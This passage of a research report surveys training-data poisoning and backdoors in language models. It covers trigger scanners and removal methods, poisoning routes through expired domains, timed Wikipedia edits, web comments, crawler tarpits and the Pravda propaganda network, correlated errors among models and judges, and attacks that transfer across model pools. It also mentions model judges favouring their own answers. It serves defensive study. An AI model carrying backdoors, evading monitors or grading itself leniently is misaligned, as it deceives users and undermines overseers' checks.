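A low threshold makes filtering harder. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker plants 1,000, a filter that catches 70% of them still leaves 300. The agent attack should be easier to catch when it uses the full half a million documents, because they would all repeat the same unusual command, even if each looked harmless by itself. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model.

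There is therefore good evidence that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure of the risk of a simple backdoor. The evidence is much weaker on how many poisoned documents it would take to put a harmful backdoor in a leading commercial model.

### Searching for a trigger

One successful inspection can protect everyone who uses a model, but the inspector usually has to search for an unknown trigger.

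Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests whether phrases from those fragments attract an unusual amount of the model's attention or make its answers unusually predictable. Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

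*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would flag about 20,000 clean models on a hub with two million. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the output varies, and it can't inspect a model whose weights are secret.

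*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inspector had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method did best. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

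That result is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates. Searching a model's whole vocabulary would cover any single-token trigger, but pairs of tokens from a pool of 24,000 already give 576 million combinations. More sophisticated searches, which adjusted the text step by step, never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could distinguish most of these from real triggers by measuring how each affected the model's internal calculations.

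Some backdoors are easier to find because phrases related to their trigger also set them off. In one model, phrases about Joe Biden were meant to trigger the backdoor, but the names of other American presidents also did so up to 97% of the time. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases related to a trigger. On a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, it ranked several phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an inspector narrow the search for the trigger.

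It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes monitors that read a model's internal values and could detect almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. Those were controlled experiments with deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the monitor might train a model to evade it.

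### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data worked against backdoors for Souly and colleagues, but it is not dependable. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a backdoored search component that finds documents for an AI agent. After the component was trained further on 27,500 clean examples, with or without first deleting 30% of its weights, the agent still scored 23 to 30 percentage points lower on questions with the trigger than on those without it.

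Pruning, or deleting parts of a model, can also damage its useful abilities. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter. Pruning worked less well against backdoors that made answers hostile. At the most extreme setting, these backdoors became more effective, while the models' general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

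Another approach, unlearning, trains the model not to give the attacker's answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that the trigger often still works afterward but produces a different wrong answer, so a test that checks only for the attacker's answer would miss the problem. The paper proposes training the model to respond the same way with and without the trigger, which requires the developer to know the trigger or have a good guess at it.

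*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a possible way around this, in which developers plant their own backdoor and then remove it, hoping to weaken unknown ones too. *Backdoor in the Loop* tested a version of this on its search component. The training completely removed the developers' backdoor, but training for longer did not consistently improve protection against the attacker's.

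A more specialised method trains a model to behave well even while someone disturbs its internal numerical values. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this made it easier to remove the poisoned behaviour from the models tested, without the developer needing to know the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the repair worked. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning would be more certain, if the developer can find the poisoned documents and leave them out.

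## Can an outsider get poisoned text into training data?

An outsider who wants to poison training data has to publish the text somewhere, wait for a crawler (a program that copies web pages) to collect it, and hope that the developer's filters keep it. Outsiders have already got nonsense and propaganda into public training datasets. It is much harder to tell whether any of it has changed a commercial model, because companies rarely disclose what they collect or discard.

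### Expired domains and well-timed edits

The first demonstration mostly concerned pictures. Sharing hundreds of millions of image files is expensive and legally awkward, so makers of large image datasets often publish only web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some website owners later stop paying for their domain names. Anyone who buys one can choose which pictures later users receive under the old captions.

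In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two image datasets. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures. When the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of tests. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

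They looked for signs that someone had already tried this and found none. One domain in an older dataset had changed hands and was serving different images, but the new owner was a speculator showing adverts.

Carlini and colleagues' second attack used Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. A bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if volunteers later undo it. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, which would let an attacker time edits to be captured. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into as many as 25.3% in one other language. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

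Carlini and colleagues proposed simple defences. The makers of a list can publish a hash of each picture (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and the downloading software can discard files that don't match. Wikipedia can copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted volunteers make in the meantime. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

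Six datasets now include hashes, and the most popular downloading tool can check them, but three large datasets released after the paper did not include any. Checking hashes also discards good data, because websites resize and recompress pictures for harmless reasons. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

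A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone listed it, so it can't detect poison that was there from the start. Such poison is the main danger with the web archive Common Crawl. The archive keeps its own copy of each page, which a later owner of the domain can't alter, but nobody checks the billions of pages for malicious text before the archive stores them.

### Comments on other people's pages

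An attacker doesn't need to own a website, since many sites publish comments from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces a method called HalfLife to estimate how often such a comment would reach a training dataset. It multiplies three chances:

- **The page has comments.** This was true of 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive.
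- **The comment stays in the extracted text.** The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text. The software that extracts readable text from a page kept 71.9% of them.
- **The page passes the filters.** Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the public filters behind Dolma 3, the dataset for the open Olmo 3 models.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The HalfLife study gives a range of 100,000 to one million and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

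The true number could be far lower, because the 190,000 includes the 97% of pages that have no comments. A spammer would skip those and need only about 6,300 comments. The number could also be much higher, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Many sites also block or delete spam, which the researchers couldn't measure because they posted nothing on real websites. The formula also doesn't account for whether the crawler comes back after the comment appears.

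The test comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain roughly 12,500 tokens, about a thirtieth of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. Their poisoned text was gibberish, and some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which can remove such text. In a test of this rewriting, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

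The researchers then tested whether claims of that kind change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included statements favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these statements made up 0.1% of the tokens, the models' preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good answers, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift (about 40%) and the largest kept 2.6 (about 14%).

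If that trend continues, a preference planted this way would be hard to notice in a commercial model, which is far larger and gets far more post-training. By contrast, larger models kept more of Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. This may be because clean post-training never includes a backdoor's trigger, but may well include questions that ask the model to compare two things fairly, which would weaken a planted preference.

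The doses were also high for an attacker who relies on comments. Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, equals about 10,000 comments for the largest model. At the estimated odds, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to place that many.

Buying adverts turned out not to be a way to get text into training data, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of websites at once. Common Crawl stores a page before its adverts load, and the researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots. They then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, which did load the adverts. Most of the adverts sat in separate frames that the page's own text doesn't include, and none of the text outside the frames came from an advertiser.

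### Traps for crawlers

Some people already feed junk to AI crawlers on purpose. Tarpits trap crawlers in an endless series of machine-generated pages to waste their time, while poisoning services supply text and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of such tools from the web into public datasets.

They started with eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving this material. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first half of 2026, but developers of the tools ran all three. The archive had no record of the one independent site that used the poisoning service, Poison Fountain, so it is unclear whether ordinary users of these tools have got any poisoned text into the archive.

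The 564 and 250 figures aren't comparable, because a backdoor needs many documents that teach the same link between a trigger and a behaviour. Most of the 564 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, whose pages are random sentences with nothing in common, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain.

Even fewer pages reach a finished dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a large public dataset made from Common Crawl. The two monthly crawls used for that part contained 36 Nepenthes pages, but only one of them was in FineWeb, among more than 443 million other documents.

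The results for code are more worrying. Human checkers found defects, such as reversed logic or calls to functions that don't exist, in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the public filters used for the coding model StarCoder2, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters check whether code is well formed but don't test whether it works. But StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the flawed code to one.

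The filters for three public datasets kept very different shares of Poison Fountain's text: 0.1% for DCLM, 13.0% for FineWeb and 50.8% for C4. None of them rejected any of the text for its mistakes. Checking for mistakes automatically is hard. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92, but six language models agreed with the humans at only 0.16 to 0.57. Blocking known sources is easier, since people who run tools like Poison Fountain often announce their addresses.

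The study by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that junk can get into public datasets. They did not train a model on any of this material, so the study can't show whether the junk does any harm.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to feed false text to AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites collect posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish nothing original. They published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

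Very few people seem to read them. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the intended readers might be AI systems. Its researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Leaked documents suggest that at least one Russian contractor had the same idea. *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, Главком's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a plan by the Social Design Agency for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan is evidence of what the agency intended, but not that it succeeded.

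Audits of chatbots have produced wildly different figures:

| Audit | Answers tested | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | Ten narrow and three broad questions on such claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from five models | Claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions | About 17% |
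| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran the audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in response to NewsGuard's. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had counted some answers that warned the reader about the claim. In their test, 8% of answers (34) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

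They attribute most of the links to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. The links turned up for narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links should have turned up for questions of every kind.

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a story has the best chance if nobody else covers it, and nobody else will have covered an invented event. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create voids on purpose. Their results count against the stronger claim that millions of articles had changed what chatbots generally say about the war, but the researchers asked only 13 questions, all in English and on a single day.

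Later audits fit this picture. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose questions from known voids, so its 70% figure is closer to a worst case than to what users normally see. Many of those answers came with a warning or a rebuttal. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral Large in about 34%. In the Demos study, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% of answers rebutted the claims outright. The German broadcaster NDR tried 30 queries, and chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

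### Retrieved or learned?

None of these audits can establish that the false claims came from training data. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and pass the text of the pages they find to the model. A false claim on one of those pages can end up in the answer even if it was not in the training data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes this, although its headline refers to training data.

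One of GDI's questions shows the effect of retrieval rather than training. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but GDI says they had not. GDI asked both models about it soon afterwards, almost certainly too soon for either to have learned the claim in training. Claude cited Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

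The distinction matters because a search tool can stop using a bad site immediately, while a false claim learned in training remains in the weights until someone retrains the model. But blocking sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. About as many answers as before still agreed with the false claim, perhaps because other sites had repeated it, though the sample was too small to tell.

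Better evidence of learned influence comes from state media that governments publish openly. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Material that is rare in a dataset overall can therefore make up a large share of a model's training text on one subject.

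Waight and colleagues then trained an existing Llama 2 model further on such articles. After 6,400 of them, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. This result probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the researchers added them at the end, with no clean training afterward.

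Commercial models show signs of the same influence. They completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media 3–10% of the time, so they had evidently trained on some of it. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often, though that may be partly because they memorise more text in general. Human raters also judged the models' Chinese answers more favourable to the government than their English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese and English text differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that state media is the cause.

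### One archive, many models

Some languages are much more exposed than others. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state-media articles, including duplicates, in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. These articles made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so not all of it is propaganda.

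The independent outlets are disappearing from the English data, though. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of its state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, which count Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues trace the latest jump mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Each publisher had its own reasons, but together they have left the controlled outlets with a larger share of the data.

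Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and everything in DCLM and FineWeb, so a single bad page in its archive could reach all three datasets and every model trained on them. Flaws in large image datasets spread in a similar way, because researchers often build smaller collections from them. Text datasets drawn from the same source still differ somewhat because their filters differ. For example, text that DCLM's filters almost always reject has an even chance of getting through C4's.

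Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how their filters compare with public ones. The HalfLife study and *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested only public filters, and the companies' own crawlers may collect different pages. A few developers disclose their filtering choices. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a model for European languages, states that its developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data. Larger companies may do the same without announcing it.

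This secrecy hinders attackers as well. They can test their text on FineWeb's published filters as often as they like, but they have to guess what a private filter rejects. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company removed a known bad source, or whether two competitors trained on the same poisoned page.

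## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Competing models learn from much of the same text, so a second model may not be an independent check on the first. It could make the same mistake and appear to confirm the first model's answer. The overall rate of agreement doesn't show how often this happens, because two good models agree on most questions by getting them right. Even models that rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary questions may share a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

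### How often do wrong answers match?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both missed. Their largest dataset, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Models choosing among the wrong options at random would match 12.7% of the time, but these models matched 42.3% of the time. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

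Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and they would pick the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, the score is 0.36, where zero means no more agreement than chance. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

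Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same link, but its strength varied between datasets. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in matching errors, while sharing a developer added 2.2. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy added about 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for sharing a developer and another 7.6 for sharing a base architecture.

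Random choice is a low baseline because exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so even students who had never met would match more often than chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that "excess" agreement depends on the baseline, and that a baseline which ignores question difficulty can make unrelated models look connected. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the link between capability and similar errors, since Goel and colleagues found errors only slightly more alike on harder questions.

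Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap in models' errors. Suppose 2% of the listed answers are wrong, and a strong model answers all of those questions correctly but misses 3% of the others. About two-fifths of its apparent errors are then correct answers marked wrong, and other strong models would appear to share them. For a weak model that misses 30% of the other questions, the figure is at most 6%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main problem there.

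### Why would rivals share errors?

Rival companies train on much of the same text, and Ghanem points out that they also build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Nobody has established how much each of these contributes to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues' early analysis suggests that the link between capability and shared mistakes is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to remove it.

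*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when one dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same case. If a model fails because of random choices made during training, retraining with different random choices can help. But if it fails because the dataset contains nothing like the case, every other model trained on that dataset has the same gap.

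Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members are well qualified in an unusual way. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Ten models trained on a sample that missed the group could all reject its members, and adding an eleventh model trained on the same sample wouldn't help. A random sample of 5,000 applicants would have only a 0.7% chance of missing the group.

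### What is a panel of models worth?

Taking a vote among models is much less useful when they make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models judging other models' work was worth only about 2.2 independent voters and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Shared Item-Level Error* reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. At that level, 30 estimates, each from a different model, would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

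Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on one benchmark, almost the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Six leading models together were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. The error correlation between leading models and weaker, open-weight ones was only 0.07.

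*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure overstates the panel's ability, because with 15 models, at least one will often be right by luck.

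Adding weaker models to a majority vote can make it less accurate, even when their errors are independent of the strong model's. Suppose one strong model is wrong 10% of the time and two weaker ones are each wrong 30% of the time, all independently. On questions with two options, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for the strong model alone.

A weaker model can be more useful for flagging possible errors. If a person reviews every case where the strong model and one of the weaker ones disagree, they miss only the 3% of cases where both are wrong. But they have to review 34% of all cases.

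A weaker but more varied group of models can also do better when the models vote on an answer. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% got it wrong because almost all its GPT models made the same error. The paper proves that if errors were independent, the best choice would be the most accurate models.

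### When one model marks another's work

If a model and the one checking its work make the same mistake, the checker marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led model judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as incorrect.

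Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers did not vary how similar the models were, so the study can't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

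AI models used as judges also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

A judge from another company would avoid this self-preference but may still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In the same study, replacing a single judge with a two-stage check gained 10.0 points where the check's errors were least like the judge's and 3.0 points where they were most alike. That comparison covers just six set-ups, but it suggests choosing a checker by its measured errors rather than by its maker. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence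 and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly proposes using errors to test whether models are dependent, because agreement may mean only that both models saw the test questions in training.

Even a checker that makes quite different errors may not be enough. Ghanem notes that a panel of judges, whatever its size, checks software against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. If the specification is wrong, all the judges may approve a program that meets it but does the wrong thing.

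### A better algorithm and worse hiring

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can all end up worse off after adopting an algorithm that is more accurate than their own staff. In their main model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking of the candidates, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available.

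Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. Each firm's staff rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, at 66%, 20% and 14%. Neither method has any preference between the two bad candidates. A firm's chance of hiring the good one is then:

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its staff** | 44.0% | 41.9% |
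| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 48.2% | 43.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 43% chance instead of the 44% it would have had if neither had.

The loss comes from giving up a second opinion. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person in the top two, which happens 86% of the time. If both use staff, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm's staff judge the candidates independently and succeed 70% of the time. This adds 28 percentage points, for a total of 88%.

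Both firms would be better off sharing a much more accurate algorithm, such as one that ranked the good candidate in the top two 95% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are also small. In one, total hiring quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in this general kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

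But an average can hide what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

The researchers then simulated a market where each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs liked them better, because the applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lack of diversity.

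### Traders who read the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act alike in financial markets. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and recorded what each would buy or sell. They then subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what remained.

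More capable models had more similar remainders. Strong models from different companies were more correlated than weak ones from the same company, and sharing a company had no detectable effect. But apparently only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, so the study could easily have missed such an effect. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to things like price trends, so not all of it is error. Combining any number of such models would still leave about half the variation found in a single model's remainder.

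Ross and colleagues then simulated a market where AI agents traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the AI agents acted alike and were right, and prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so this was closer to an attack than an ordinary mistake. Each simulated market used only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have been less affected by the comments.

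Automated selling rules can cause more damage than correlated opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated investors who get advice from AI agents built on a few models. At current market shares, all the agents' opinions together counted for about as much as those of two independent investors, and perfect diversity of providers would raise this only to 3.5. But diversity did not reduce market-wide selling. The models' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, while the large sell-offs came from automated rules that sold when prices fell or became volatile. This result depends on how Kohli built the simulation, but it is a good reason to find out which shared component causes the damage before replacing the models.

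### Do people pick up the models' errors?

If people copy AI forecasts, they could also copy the errors that the models share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

That number makes the models look more flawed than they are, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. A better sign of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

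Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the AI models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so this is weak evidence that AI had no influence. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the three models, because as a group they were far more accurate than any of them.

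The models may have learned common human biases from their training text, rather than people picking up the models' errors. Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters' errors already followed a similar pattern to the models' across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87, but five areas are too few to be sure.

The trading and forecasting studies are compatible because they test different steps. Ross and colleagues found that AI agents can act on the same false information, while Spiro asked whether skilled people adopt the models' errors. We can learn little from either study about ordinary users who rely on a chatbot and have no track record to protect.

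### How many attacks would it take?

An attacker can deliberately search for an input that makes several models misbehave. An attack developed against one model often works on others, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in image classifiers more than a decade ago, and Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that it also happens between language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

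The transfer rate measures how widely one attack works across models. Testing models separately measures how many models an attacker could break by using a new attack on each. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure between these two, called systemic adversarial robustness. It is the fewest distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low score means that a few attacks are enough to break that share.

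Suppose there are six models and three possible attacks:

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| B | 1, 2 and 5 |
| C | 3, 4 and 6 |

Attack A alone breaks two-thirds of the pool, so the score for that share is 1/6, or 0.17. Breaking all six models takes two attacks, B and C, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. If every attack worked on only one model, the attacker would need six attacks and the score would be 1. Testing each model separately would give the same result in both cases, since all six can be broken.

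Mathematicians call this a set-cover problem. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a program that searches for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats the search on the rest. In the example, it would start with A and then need both B and C, so it would report three attacks when two are enough. The researchers prove that, with eight models, this shortcut never reports more than about three times the true minimum, as long as every search finds the best available attack. Real searches can miss attacks, so the published figures are upper bounds, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

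The researchers trained every model in two pools on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and then on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a model as broken if it gave a harmful answer, according to an automated classifier. Over 100 harmful requests, the average number of attacks needed to break every model fell at each stage:

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
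|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Most of the fall in the larger pool came after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while in the smaller pool it came after training on Claude's. Neither teacher was consistently worse. Unlike the backdoors in the earlier distillation experiments, these weaknesses were not planted.

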